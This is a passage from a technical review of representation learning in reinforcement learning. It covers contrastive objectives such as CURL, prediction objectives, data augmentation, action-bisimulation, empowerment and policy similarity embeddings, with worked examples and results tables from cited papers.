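where W is a learned matrix and qᵀWk scores the similarity of two inputs. (Srinivas and colleagues print the formula without its minus sign, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) restores.) The fraction is the probability that a classifier gives to the positive when it has to pick it out of K candidates.

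With four candidates, an encoder that gives every image the same features scores them all equally, so the positive gets probability 1/4 and the loss is log 4, about 1.39. The loss falls to 0.34 if the positive scores 2 and each negative 0, and to 0.05 if the positive scores 4. The negatives therefore prevent the encoder from collapsing everything to one point, since that would do no better than guessing. A bisimulation encoder can collapse this way with zero loss when rewards are absent.

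### CURL and random crops

CURL adds this loss to a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as soft actor-critic. The agent draws a batch of observations from its replay buffer, each a short stack of consecutive frames, and cuts two random 84 × 84 windows from each 100 × 100 image. The encoder turns the first crop into the query. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, turns the other crop into the positive. Crops of the other observations in the batch are the negatives. The contrastive loss and the errors in the agent's action values both train the first encoder.

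After 100,000 steps on the DeepMind Control Suite, CURL's median performance was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment. On most of the 16 tasks, CURL matched soft actor-critic trained on the true state. On 26 Atari games, its median performance was 1.2 times that of earlier methods, and it beat the algorithm it was built on in 19 of them. These 2020 results measure how fast an agent learns in an unchanging environment, so they provide little evidence about generalisation. CURL also uses the crops for reinforcement learning, not just for the contrastive loss, so comparing it with agents that see whole images can't show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from the cropping.

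### What a pair asserts

The window can go in 17 × 17 = 289 places, and two windows can differ by up to 16 pixels in each direction. Training the encoder to match them therefore assumes that moving the whole scene by up to 16 pixels makes no difference. This is nearly true in the jumping task, because the gap between agent and obstacle stays the same. But only the central 68 × 68 pixels (46% of the image) appear in every crop, so an obstacle near the edge can be in the query and missing from the positive.

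The assertion fails where the correct action depends on position on the screen. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) uses a 15 × 15 grid in which the goal is always the central square. An agent one square to the left of the centre should move right, and an agent one square to the right should move left. Shifting the image by two squares makes the first situation look like the second, unless the edge of the grid is in view.

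Experiments with CURL have used different augmentations. Rudolph and colleagues replaced the crops with random noise, because the agent in their tasks is so small that fine detail matters. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark of sliding-tile puzzles, uses greyscale conversion and shuffled colour channels instead. So "CURL" can mean an encoder trained to ignore position, pixel noise or colour, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

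Using other images as negatives also assumes that whatever distinguishes two images is worth keeping. Suppose each image shows a robot in front of a different video frame. Two crops of the same image share a background, so the encoder can easily match them by it, and the loss trains the encoder to store a distractor. When Rudolph and colleagues put videos behind a maze task, their noise-based CURL did badly, as did agents that learned from pixels without pre-training.

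### Three objectives for prediction

A pair can also consist of an observation and a later one, which serves as the positive. Rakelly and colleagues asked which ways of relating features over time keep enough information for control. They measured this with mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), which is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty H about X, in bits. Z stands for features, A for the action and t for the time step.

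| Objective | What it maximises | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Yes |
| State-only | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | No |
| Inverse | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ given Zₜ) | No |

In their experiments, they trained the first two with the same kind of contrastive loss, varying only whether the query included the action.

The proof for the forward objective is by contradiction. Features computed from states cannot predict the future better than the states do, so the objective reaches its maximum only if the features keep all the information in the states that helps to predict the next state. If the features had lost information about the return, they would also have lost information about the states that follow, because the return depends on the present only through those states. The objective would then not be at its maximum. The features therefore keep all the information about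 the return, and because action values are expected returns, two states with the same features must have the same value for every action, for any reward function.

This holds only if the reward depends on the state alone. For example, suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at every step, and only the button matching its colour gives a reward. The lamp's colour can't be predicted from earlier steps and doesn't help predict later ones, so an encoder can maximise the objective without representing it. An agent using those features would press the right one of the two buttons half the time.

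Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample for the state-only objective. It has four states, s₀ to s₃, two equally frequent actions and a reward at s₂. To reach s₂, the agent needs one action in s₀ and the other in s₃. To make the arithmetic explicit, I assume the wrong action leads to s₁ from either state, and that from s₁ and s₂ one action leads to s₀ and the other to s₃.

All four states are equally common, so the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the present state removes 1 bit. If the encoder merges s₀ and s₃, the next features have 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the present features again removes 1 bit. The state-only objective therefore scores both encoders the same, although the merged one loses information the agent needs to choose its action. The forward objective gives the full encoder 2 bits and the merged one only 1. Value iteration, a standard planning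 algorithm, earned a return of 1.0 on the original states but 0.5 on the merged ones, because in the merged state either action appears to lead to the reward half the time.

The inverse objective fails in a similar way. In a second example, features that merge two states still identify every action from the features before and after it, but the same action leads to different rewards from the two states. The return again falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Training the features to also predict the immediate reward does not help if the merged states themselves give the same reward.

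### The lost fruit and the lost gripper

Rakelly and colleagues found that the inverse objective left the fruit in *catcher* out of its representation whether the training moves were random or came from an optimal policy, so random moves alone do not explain the omission.

In a test of the state-only objective, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action determines whether the gripper is open, so one cannot predict its next position from its present one without knowing the action. A network trained to read the gripper's position from the features learned with this objective did no better than chance. The agent learned to move under the fruit but opened or closed the gripper at random. In both games, features from the forward objective worked at least as well as features learned from reward alone.

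Rakelly and colleagues also trained networks on sufficient and insufficient features to reproduce near-optimal action values directly. The average error was about the same for both, but the policies derived from the insufficient features were worse. They suspect that small errors in a few states changed the agent's behaviour. If so, an encoder can look adequate when judged by average error even though it has lost the variable that determines a critical action.

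Rakelly and colleagues then covered the background with ten coloured circles, drawn afresh at every time step. Agents that learned end to end from the images did poorly in both games, and the gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives widened. The forward objective can drop these circles because they are unpredictable. Circles that bounce around the screen are a harder test because their present positions predict their next ones. The forward objective still gave useful features in that test, but they warn that a more complex background could use up the capacity of a limited encoder.

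For example, suppose that ten circles and one fruit can each be in 16 positions, and that all of them move predictably and independently. Each object then contributes 4 bits, for a total of 44. An encoder with room for 40 bits has to leave one object out, and the objective loses the same 4 bits whether that object is a circle or the fruit. Because the objective is meant to preserve information for every possible reward, it does not favour the fruit, even though the current reward depends only on the fruit.

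### Augmentation as an assertion made by hand

An agent can also train directly on altered images, without a contrastive loss, as if the alteration had changed nothing. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, identify two assumptions behind this practice. "Optimality invariance" is meant to make learning faster. In terms of action values, it says that an altered image τ(o) satisfies

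Q∗(τ(o), a) = Q∗(o, a) for every action a.

"Prior-based diversity" is meant to improve generalisation and relies on the designer's knowledge of how environments may differ. It helps only if the variety it introduces resembles the variety the agent will encounter.

Their formal framework gives all environments the same rewards and dynamics and lets only their appearance differ, which rules out a change of relevance by definition, as the exogenous process did for bisimulation. But it is hard to decide what counts as appearance, even in their own example. For a self-driving car, they list the style of the buildings, the colour of the car and the number of people walking beside the road as irrelevant, although a careful driver slows down when the pavement is crowded.

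Data augmentation can completely remove a task-relevant variable, such as the colour of a traffic light. If a grey street has a single lamp that is either pure red or pure green, randomly shuffling the image's red, green and blue channels leaves the greys unchanged but makes the lamp red, green or blue with probability 1/3 each, whichever colour it was originally. The two situations then produce identical distributions of images, so no encoder can tell them apart. If the street had separate lamps, one above the other, their position would survive the shuffle and the agent could use that instead. Converting the single-lamp image to greyscale usually preserves a difference, since pure green usually comes out brighter than pure red, but a darker green can match the red exactly.

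Augmentation can also make training unstable. Q-learning trains its estimate for one image towards a target computed from the next image. If the next image is also randomly recoloured, the target fluctuates needlessly. SVEA (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) computes the target from the unaltered next image and trains the estimates for both the altered and the unaltered current image towards it. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) argued that this approach works mainly for changes such as colour, and less well for geometric changes such as shifts and rotations. Their method, SADA, also applies augmentation selectively to the policy's inputs.

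Neither method checks whether the alteration changes the right action, but keeping unaltered images in training limits the damage. Suppose that red and green are equally common in the single-lamp street, that stopping is worth 10 at red and 0 at green, and that driving on is worth 0 at red and 10 at green. An agent trained only on shuffled images learns a value of 5 for both actions. If altered and unaltered images count equally, four-fifths of the lamps that look red really are red. When a lamp looks red, the agent then learns a value of 8 for stopping and 2 for driving on, so it still stops. Unaltered images help less with a contrastive loss that pairs each image with its shuffled copy, because the loss penalises any difference between their features.

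Some methods try to preserve the pixels that matter to the task. Task-aware Lipschitz augmentation, from Yuan and colleagues in 2022, estimates how sensitive the agent is to each part of the image and alters only the parts that have little effect. MaDi, from Grooten and colleagues in 2023, adds a small network that learns from the reward which pixels to mask before the agent sees them. Such methods can preserve a traffic light once the agent has learned to respond to it. Their weakness is that they estimate importance from the current task and agent. If all obstacles in training are red, training gives neither method a signal to preserve colour.

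### Keeping what the agent can control

A designer who does not want to list nuisances by hand can instead keep what the agent's actions affect. An inverse model does this over a single step, but it is short-sighted: a wall changes the effect of an action only when the agent is next to it. Rudolph and colleagues extend the horizon with a metric they call action-bisimulation. They first train an encoder ψ to identify the action between two consecutive states, with a penalty on the size of its features. They then replace the reward difference in the bisimulation metric with a difference in ψ:

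d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = (1 − c)·‖ψ(sᵢ) − ψ(sⱼ)‖₁ + c·E[ W(P(· | sᵢ, a), P(· | sⱼ, a); d) ].

E averages over uniformly random actions a, so the metric depends on neither a reward nor a particular policy. The recursion lets a distant wall affect the features, just as ordinary bisimulation lets a distant reward affect them. When Rudolph and colleagues added single obstacles to the grid, ψ responded only to obstacles next to the agent, while the final encoder also responded to some that were further away. When the agent was in a corridor it could not leave, the final encoder did not respond to obstacles outside the corridor.

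The encoders were trained on random moves and then adjusted by reinforcement learning. The table gives the final scores (higher is better). Habitat is a simulator built from 3D scans of buildings.

| Pre-training | Grid navigation | Point mass | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-bisimulation | −14.3 | −30.8 | 0.775 |
| Single-step inverse model | −12.6 | −29.7 | 0.772 |
| CURL with noise | −44.8 | −128.4 | 0.766 |
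| None | −14.5 | −128.4 | 0.728 |

By the end of training, the single-step model did about as well as the full metric. The claimed advantage is faster learning, and the learning curves, each from five runs, support this most clearly when videos play in the background. Rudolph and colleagues also describe a simple way the method can fail. If a corner of the screen displays the agent's last action, the inverse model can predict the action from that corner alone and ignore everything else, including the agent's position.

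Inverse models that span several steps can also encode noise if the policy that collected the data depends on it, because the noise then helps to predict the action. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) demonstrated this in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, using a maze with one added noise variable. When the policy was 95% independent of the noise, the features encoded little of it. As that share fell to 60% and then 20%, they encoded more and more.

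Their remedy is to let the agent collect its own data by maximising empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable outcomes it can bring about. The empowerment of a starting state s₀ is

max I(Z; S⁺ given s₀),

where Z now stands for a skill, meaning one policy out of a family, S⁺ is a later state, and the maximum is over how often the agent uses each skill. During training, a network tries to work out from s₀ and S⁺ which skill the agent was using. It sees s₀ through a "forward" encoder and S⁺ through a "backward" one. The forward encoder groups states that offer the same possible futures, and the backward encoder groups states that the agent reaches in the same ways. A locked door and an open door may look alike to the backward encoder if the same moves lead to both, but the forward encoder separates them.

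If two versions of a game differ only in which button jumps and which crouches, the forward encoder gives them the same features. A skill such as "jump" therefore keeps its meaning across the two versions, which Bastankhah and colleagues present as an advantage. But this aliasing harms an agent that acts on those features alone, because it can't tell which button to press. States s₀ and s₃ in the first counterexample from Rakelly and colleagues are aliased in the same way. The empowerment agent avoids the problem because its policy sees the full state.

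**Which variables survive.** Bastankhah and colleagues divide the state into three parts. The agent can influence y. It cannot influence w, but w affects how y changes, as wind affects a drone. It cannot influence e either, and e has no effect on y. In symbols, the next state has probability

p(y′ | y, w, a)·p(w′ | w)·p(e′ | e).

They prove that an agent can maximise empowerment while ignoring e, because reacting to e does not add to the outcomes it can bring about in y and w. If the policies and encoders also keep no more information than they need, both encoders discard e. Keeping all of y and w is harder to guarantee, and in some random environments the two encoders together still miss part of y or w. The backward encoder keeps all of both if y and w change deterministically, any two of their states are reachable from a common starting point in a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises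 empowerment over that number of steps. Its features are then sufficient for any reward that depends only on y and w.

In three simulated environments with added noise, the features varied at least about a thousand times more with the relevant variables than with the noise. A reward-driven agent trained on the frozen features did much better than one trained on the noisy state. The comparison with Deep Bisimulation for Control shows how that method depends on both prediction and reward. Its features were barely affected by noise that was independent from step to step, but they were affected by noise that persisted over time, apparently because the transition model had learned to predict it. When the reward depended on only one coordinate of the maze, its features became much less sensitive to the other coordinate. Bastankhah and colleagues present these tests as a way to probe each method's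 assumptions, not as a general ranking.

### The traffic light

Rakelly and colleagues discuss the traffic light, which the inverse objective can drop, and a car's headlights, which the state-only objective can drop because the driver controls them with a single switch. The table applies the same reasoning to the other methods, assuming that the traffic light and the headlights are clearly visible in the image.

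| Method | Colour of the traffic light | State of the headlights |
|---|---|---|
| CURL with crops | Likely kept, but with no guarantee | Likely kept, but with no guarantee |
| CURL with shuffled colours | Lost, unless the lamp's position reveals it | Likely kept |
| Forward objective | Kept, because it predicts the next colour | Kept |
| State-only objective | Kept, for the same reason | May be lost |
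| Inverse objective | May be lost | Kept |
| Action-bisimulation | Lost in an empty town | Kept, if needed to identify the action |
| Empowerment | Depends on the traffic | Kept, under the conditions above |

Whether a traffic light's colour matters for empowerment depends on the other vehicles on the road. In a town with no other vehicles, a red light does not change what the steering and brakes do, so its colour belongs to e and, under the theory, a minimal encoder drops it. In a town with cross traffic that obeys the lights, a car that runs a red light may be hit and stopped. The colour then affects what the car can do, so it belongs to w. Both towns impose the same fine for running the light, but the guarantee covers a reward that includes the fine only in the town with cross traffic.

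Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that this limitation applies to every representation based on control. In their example, the encoder leaves out a visible goal because the agent cannot move it. In their experiments they let reinforcement learning modify the encoder afterwards, and they suggest adding ordinary reward-based bisimulation on top of it. Both fixes need rewards that depend on the missing variable, so a driving agent would have to run some red lights before its encoder learned to represent them.

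## Policy similarity: keeping what affects the optimal action

Agarwal and colleagues build a representation that groups states by the correct action. Two states belong together if the optimal policy acts the same way in both and continues to do so afterwards, whatever rewards it earns. Such a representation would keep the colour of a traffic light in an empty town, because a driver should still stop at red, whereas an encoder based on control would drop it.

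They argue that an encoder that compares states by their rewards can separate states that need the same action or merge states that need different ones. Suppose two games require the same two actions in the same order, and each correct action earns 1 in the first game and 3 in the second. With γ = 0.9, the bisimulation metric under the optimal policy puts the start of the first game 3.8 away from the start of the second, but only 2.9 away from the second game's middle state, where the agent needs a different action. Tripling the rewards changes which state is nearest but not what the agent should do. In the jumping task, the problem is instead that the encoder merges states that earn the same rewards but need different actions.

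### The metric on two short runs

The policy similarity metric keeps the form of the policy-dependent bisimulation metric but compares actions instead of rewards:

d∗(x, y) = D(π∗(x), π∗(y)) + γ·W(P∗(· | x), P∗(· | y); d∗).

The states x and y usually come from different training environments, each with its own optimal policy. P∗(· | x) is the distribution of next states under the optimal policy, and D measures how much the optimal actions in x and y differ. For discrete actions, D is the total variation distance (TV), which is 0 if the two policies choose each action with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. For continuous actions, D is the sum, across action dimensions, of the absolute differences between the two policies' average actions. As with bisimulation, the recursion has a single solution.

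Two runs of the jumping task, shortened to four states each, show what the metric does. In run X, the best actions are right, jump, right, right. In run Y, the obstacle stands one step further away, so the best actions are right, right, jump, right. The environments are deterministic, so W is just the distance between the two next states, and we can work backwards from the end. The last state of each run repeats if the other run is still going. With γ = 0.9, the distances are:

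| | y₀ (right) | y₁ (right) | y₂ (jump) | y₃ (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ (right) | 1.71 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| x₁ (jump) | 1.81 | 1.9 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ (right) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ (right) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The optimal action in both starting states, x₀ and y₀, is "right", but the distance between them is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 because the policies disagree at each of the next two steps. The distance is 0 between x₀ and y₁, which are both one step before the jump, and between x₁ and y₂, where the agent jumps. The metric therefore matches states by the gap between agent and obstacle, although nobody specified that it should.

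Bisimulation under the optimal policy instead aligns the states of these two runs by their future rewards. In both runs, the agent earns 1 per step and a bonus of 100 when its third step takes it to the edge of the screen. The states x₁ and y₁ therefore have identical future rewards and a distance of zero, although the agent must jump in x₁ and not in y₁. The two jumping states, x₁ and y₂, are 190.9 apart because y₂ is one step closer to the bonus. An encoder trained on these distances learns to represent how far the agent has travelled, which does not determine when it should jump.

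### A bound on transfer

Suppose an agent in a new environment always copies the optimal action from the most similar state of a familiar one. Call this policy π̃, and let x̃ be the familiar state nearest to the starting state y. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

E[ Σₜ γᵗ·TV(π̃(yₜ), π∗(yₜ)) ] ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · d∗(x̃, y),

where y₀ = y and the later yₜ are the states that π̃ visits. The left-hand side is the discounted amount of disagreement between the copied policy and the optimal one. A wrong action counts once when the agent takes it, and it may also lead to states where the policies disagree further. That second effect adds at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the current disagreement, and 1 + 2γ/(1 − γ) is the factor (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) in the bound. Induction over the number of steps completes the proof.

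If d∗(x̃, y) is zero, the copied policy is optimal. For other distances, the bound is often uninformative. Its left-hand side cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if d∗ is below 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.503 at γ = 0.99. A single disagreement between deterministic policies k steps ahead contributes 0.99ᵏ to the distance, which is below that threshold only if k is at least 69. Optimal runs in the jumping task contain 57 states, so the theorem is informative there for little beyond exact matches. The bound also depends on wrong actions rather than lost reward, and one mistimed jump ends the episode.

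The agent cannot use this copying scheme directly, because computing d∗ in a new environment requires the optimal policy for that environment. The theorem instead gives the encoder a target, which is to place each new state next to its match in a familiar environment. If it does, a policy learned in the familiar environment will also work in the new one. Experiments are needed to show whether a network trained on a few environments does this for unseen ones.

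### Embedding the metric with a contrastive loss

To train the encoder, Agarwal and colleagues convert distances into similarities between 0 and 1,

Γ(x, y) = exp(−d∗(x, y)/β),

where β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each state y in one optimal run, the positive x̃ is the most similar state in a run from another training environment, and the remaining states x′ of that run are the negatives. The loss is a weighted form of InfoNCE:

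ℓ = −log [ Γ(x̃, y)·exp(λs(x̃, y)) / ( Γ(x̃, y)·exp(λs(x̃, y)) + Σ (1 − Γ(x′, y))·exp(λs(x′, y)) ) ].

Here s is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and λ is a scaling constant. A small extra network computes the embeddings from the encoder's features. Agarwal and colleagues call the result policy similarity embeddings. The agent learns its policy, a linear function of the encoder's features, at the same time.

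The weights on the negatives stop the loss from pushing perfectly matched states apart, as ordinary InfoNCE would. In the worked example, x₂ and x₃ both match y₃ perfectly. One becomes the positive, and the other gets a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so the loss does not push it away from y₃. The weight on the positive is less useful. Differentiating the loss shows that a low Γ(x̃, y) slightly strengthens the pull between x̃ and y instead of weakening it. The state y₀ has no exact match in run X, so the loss draws it towards x₂ or x₃, which lie after the jump. This does no harm here because "right" is the optimal action in all three states, but the loss pairs every state with another even when the match is poor.

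### Results on the jumping task

Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from the same 18 optimal runs that the agent imitates. They arranged the training tasks in three ways. In the "wide" grid, they are spread out and most test tasks lie between them. In the "narrow" grid, they are close together and the agent must extrapolate. The third arrangement draws them at random for each run. The table gives the percentage of the 268 test tasks solved, averaged over 100 runs. Random convolution, a form of data augmentation, passes each image through a random filter, which changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes.

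| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and weight penalty | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Bisimulation transfer | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random convolution | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random convolution and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

On the wide grid, adding policy similarity to random convolution raises the score by 36 points, while adding bisimulation lowers it by 9. The standard deviation between runs also falls from 24.2 with random convolution alone to 10.1 with policy similarity. Bisimulation transfer copies actions between states using the exact bisimulation metric, without any learning. To compute the metric, Agarwal and colleagues used the rewards and dynamics of the test tasks, which no real agent would have. Bisimulation transfer still did worse than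 policy similarity on two of the three grids.

On the narrow grid, policy similarity without augmentation solves fewer than one task in ten, no better than ordinary regularisation. With augmentation, it solves about half, mostly those close to the training tasks. The metric identifies the right matches among the training runs, but the network does not reliably extend them to obstacle positions far from those seen in training.

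The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of metric. Agarwal and colleagues also trained encoders with a squared loss that tries to reproduce each distance exactly, as Deep Bisimulation for Control does. All four combinations used random convolution on the wide grid:

| Metric | Squared loss | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation under the optimal policy | 41.4 | 23.1 |
| Policy similarity | 17.5 | 87.0 |

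Policy similarity with the squared loss scores far below random convolution alone. In a two-dimensional plot of its features, only the jumping states of different tasks lined up, and the other matching states stayed apart. The contrastive loss enforces a metric more strictly, which improves results with policy similarity and worsens them with bisimulation, as expected if bisimulation matches the wrong states. This makes the alignment explanation fairly convincing, although the 87% was achieved by the combination, not by the metric alone.

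They chose the training settings using 54 unseen tasks from the wide grid (56 according to the appendix). Every task outside the training set is a test task, so the test set must include these validation tasks. This overlap may inflate the wide-grid scores somewhat, but they tuned the competing methods the same way and kept the settings fixed for the other two grids.

Because optimal policies are hard to obtain, Agarwal and colleagues also computed the metric from policies that choose the wrong action with probability ε. Performance stayed close to its best level up to ε = 0.4 and fell only at ε = 0.5, where the policy is random. They also prove that the error in the metric is at most the long-term difference between the imperfect and optimal policies, summed over the two states being compared.

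This test is easier than it looks. With two actions, the distance between opposite choices shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, while the distance between matching choices stays at zero. If the same runs were compared at ε = 0.4, every entry in the worked example would be a fifth of its former value, and every state would keep its nearest match. The agent also continued to imitate perfect actions, so the errors affected only the metric. A policy that consistently jumped too early in some tasks would be a harder test, because it would cause the metric to match the wrong states.

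### The coloured version

In the coloured version, where the agent must jump over red obstacles and strike green ones, random convolution removes information the agent needs. The training tasks for both colours used the wide grid. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved over 100 runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Method | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 6.2 (0.4) | 99.6 (0.2) |
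| Dropout and weight penalty | 19.5 (0.2) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Random convolution and policy similarity | 29.8 (1.3) | 99.6 (0.2) |
| Policy similarity | 37.9 (1.9) | 100.0 (0.0) |

The green column is not very informative, since an agent that always moves right will strike every green obstacle. On red obstacles, random convolution falls from the best single method to the worst. It recolours red and green obstacles at random, so the agent sees similar images whose correct action is sometimes "jump" and sometimes "right". If an agent ignores colour, its success rates on red and green obstacles cannot add up to more than 100%. Random convolution's total is only 105.8%, so its agent makes almost no use of colour. The total for policy similarity is 137.9%.

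Policy similarity keeps colour because colour affects the action. Where the agent must jump at a red obstacle but not at a green one, the two states are at least 1 apart, so the loss treats them as negatives. However, even the best method fails on more than 60% of the red tasks. Policy similarity limits the damage from a bad augmentation without undoing it. Adding random convolution raised its score from 33.6% to 87.0% when colour did not matter, but lowered it from 37.9% to 29.8% in this task, where colour does matter.

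In principle, a designer can also use the metric to test an augmentation before applying it. If τ(x) is the altered version of state x, then d∗(x, τ(x)) is zero when the alteration preserves the optimal behaviour and positive when it does not. In the coloured task, turning a red obstacle green would give a large distance at the jumping point. But calculating this distance requires the optimal policy for the altered task, so the designer must already know that green obstacles need a different action.

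### A linear system with spurious features

Irrelevant features can also mislead an agent whose observations are not images. Agarwal and colleagues used a control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. The agent observes the 20-dimensional state s only through two sets of features, 0.1·W_c·s and W_d·s, and chooses its action as a linear function of both. The matrix W_c is the same in every environment, while W_d varies.

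In any single environment, the features from W_d reveal the full state just as well as those from W_c, and they are ten times larger. An agent can therefore act perfectly in training while relying on features whose meaning will change. All the methods solved the two training environments. The table shows their average error in new environments over 100 runs, for three numbers of spurious features. The error is how much a method's cost exceeds that of a controller that sees the true state.

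| Method | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overparametrised network | 25.8 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Invariant policy optimisation | 32.6 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| Sparse weights | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Policy similarity | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Here, two observations from different environments have a policy distance of zero exactly when they come from the same state s. Agarwal and colleagues trained the agent to give such pairs the same features. If K_d holds the weights on the spurious features, and W_d and W_d′ are the matrices of the two training environments, this requires

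K_d(W_d − W_d′) = 0.

The equation alone does not force K_d to zero, because with 500 spurious features and a 20-dimensional state, it rules out at most 20 of 500 directions for the weights. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent drives K_d to zero because it tends towards simple solutions when it starts from small weights, and in their experiments K_d did go to zero. The near-perfect scores show how valuable it is to know which observations match. The competing methods did not have this information, so the comparison is less informative about how well an agent could discover the matches on its own.

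### Robots in front of videos

In the Distracting Control Suite, simulated robots perform tasks in front of videos. Agarwal and colleagues trained on two videos and tested on 30 others. They had no optimal policies for these tasks, so they first trained agents with DrQ, a version of soft actor-critic that uses random crops, and computed the metric from the resulting behaviour. To separate the effect of the metric from the effect of extra training, they also started the plain DrQ agents from the same pre-trained policies. Policy similarity still raised the average score on all six tasks.

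In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with a moving camera, which random crops do little to counter. They also identified an error in how policy similarity and Deep Bisimulation for Control estimate their metrics. Like MICo, both draw independent samples for the two states they compare, so even the distance from a state to itself can be positive. Bertran and colleagues' "entangled" estimate uses the same random numbers for both samples, which makes this distance zero. They applied the correction to policy similarity and to a reward-based metric.

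| Task | DrQ, fixed camera | With policy similarity | DrQ, moving camera | With policy similarity | Corrected policy metric | Corrected reward metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 748 | 805 | 311 | 563 | 683 | 735 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 689 | 753 | 229 | 248 | 280 | 270 |
| Cheetah run | 219 | 282 | 145 | 161 | 175 | 146 |
| Finger spin | 764 | 803 | 293 | 348 | 354 | 487 |
| Reacher easy | 943 | 962 | 613 | 680 | 666 | 574 |
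| Walker walk | 709 | 829 | 142 | 379 | 364 | 472 |

The fixed-camera scores are from Agarwal and colleagues, for pre-trained agents after 500,000 steps, and the moving-camera scores are from Bertran and colleagues, after two million steps. Each score is an average over five runs. Policy similarity improved the average score on every task, and did so again when Bertran and colleagues used a smaller network. In the moving-camera results, the improvement is clear for the walker but within the variation between runs for cartpole, cheetah and finger spin.

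The evidence for comparing actions rather than rewards is weaker. Without the correction, a version of Deep Bisimulation for Control scored below plain DrQ on five of the six tasks. With the correction, the reward metric did about as well overall as the policy metric. In these tasks, the background and camera angle affect neither the reward nor the correct action, so both metrics should ignore them. The metrics differ on the jumping task because different actions there can earn the same reward. The 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues does not test whether comparing actions is better, since all five of its metric-learning methods compare rewards.

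### What policy similarity discards

An agent must come close to solving the training tasks before it can compute the metric, so the method is of little use for learning those tasks. The metric also depends on which optimal policy the agent finds. Agarwal and colleagues assume that there is only one, but in the jumping tasks, an agent that has cleared the obstacle can jump again without harm. If the policy for one task hopped the rest of the way to the edge of the screen and the policy for another walked, the metric would treat equivalent states as different.

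Policy similarity has a more basic limit when a feature becomes relevant only after training. If every obstacle in training must be jumped over, the distance between a red and a green obstacle at the same gap is zero, and the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent them alike. In the coloured task, policy similarity preserved colour because half of the training tasks already required striking, which provided evidence that colour mattered. Random convolution then obscured that evidence.

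The metric may also merge states that a value-based algorithm has to distinguish, such as the two rooms in the corridor example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, because the metric ignores differences in reward, states at policy distance zero can be almost as far apart under bisimulation as the range of rewards allows.

The jumping agent, which learns by imitation, avoids this problem. The robot agents do estimate values and still improved, but Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric for them from action sequences that score equally well in front of either training video. In effect, the encoder learned to match images of the same movement against different backgrounds. This is a lenient test because such images have the same value as well as the same best action.

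### Grouping by action sequences since 2025

More recent methods still group situations by future behaviour, but they compare recorded actions directly instead of using a recursive metric. *CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that learn from human demonstrations. It compares sequences of 16 actions using dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence in time to line it up with another. It then treats the closest 1 to 2.5% of pairs as positives in a contrastive loss, giving closer pairs more weight.

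In five simulated tasks where the camera moved or the colours changed, robots with this pre-training succeeded 85% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the best alternative. With a fixed camera and fixed colours, the difference was much smaller. Lee and colleagues also tested three tasks on a real robot with a repositioned camera, with 20 trials each. The robot succeeded in 55 to 65% of trials, compared with 0 to 10% for one that started from a standard image-recognition network. Performance dropped sharply when the camera was outside the region used in training, much as the jumping agent struggled on tasks far from those it trained on. The demonstrations came from skilled operators, so the results do not show how well the method works with poor demonstrations. Colour varied only in a task where it did not affect the correct action.

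*Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) groups pairs of states and goals instead of single states. Two pairs receive similar features if similar short action sequences lead from the state to the goal, wherever in the environment they occur. In one test, the agent learned a task in one of five identical rooms and was then tested in the others. It succeeded in all of them, while the same algorithm without the new features failed. But the encoder had already trained on data from all five rooms, so the rooms were new only to the policy. In a larger test with 20 rooms, the agent trained in four and succeeded in 12 of the remaining 16, compared with eight for the original algorithm.

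The work on these two methods does not repeat the jumping experiments, so it supports the general idea rather than the original figures. Including the goal eases one restriction of policy similarity. An encoder that receives only the state may discard whatever the training tasks did not require. Daval and colleagues let the same state have different features for different goals, so the encoder can keep a variable that affects the actions needed for at least one goal in the data. Their method learns from recordings of near-expert behaviour, so if nobody pursued a goal in those recordings, training still does not encourage the encoder to keep the variables that goal depends on.

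## Disentanglement: keeping every factor in its own feature

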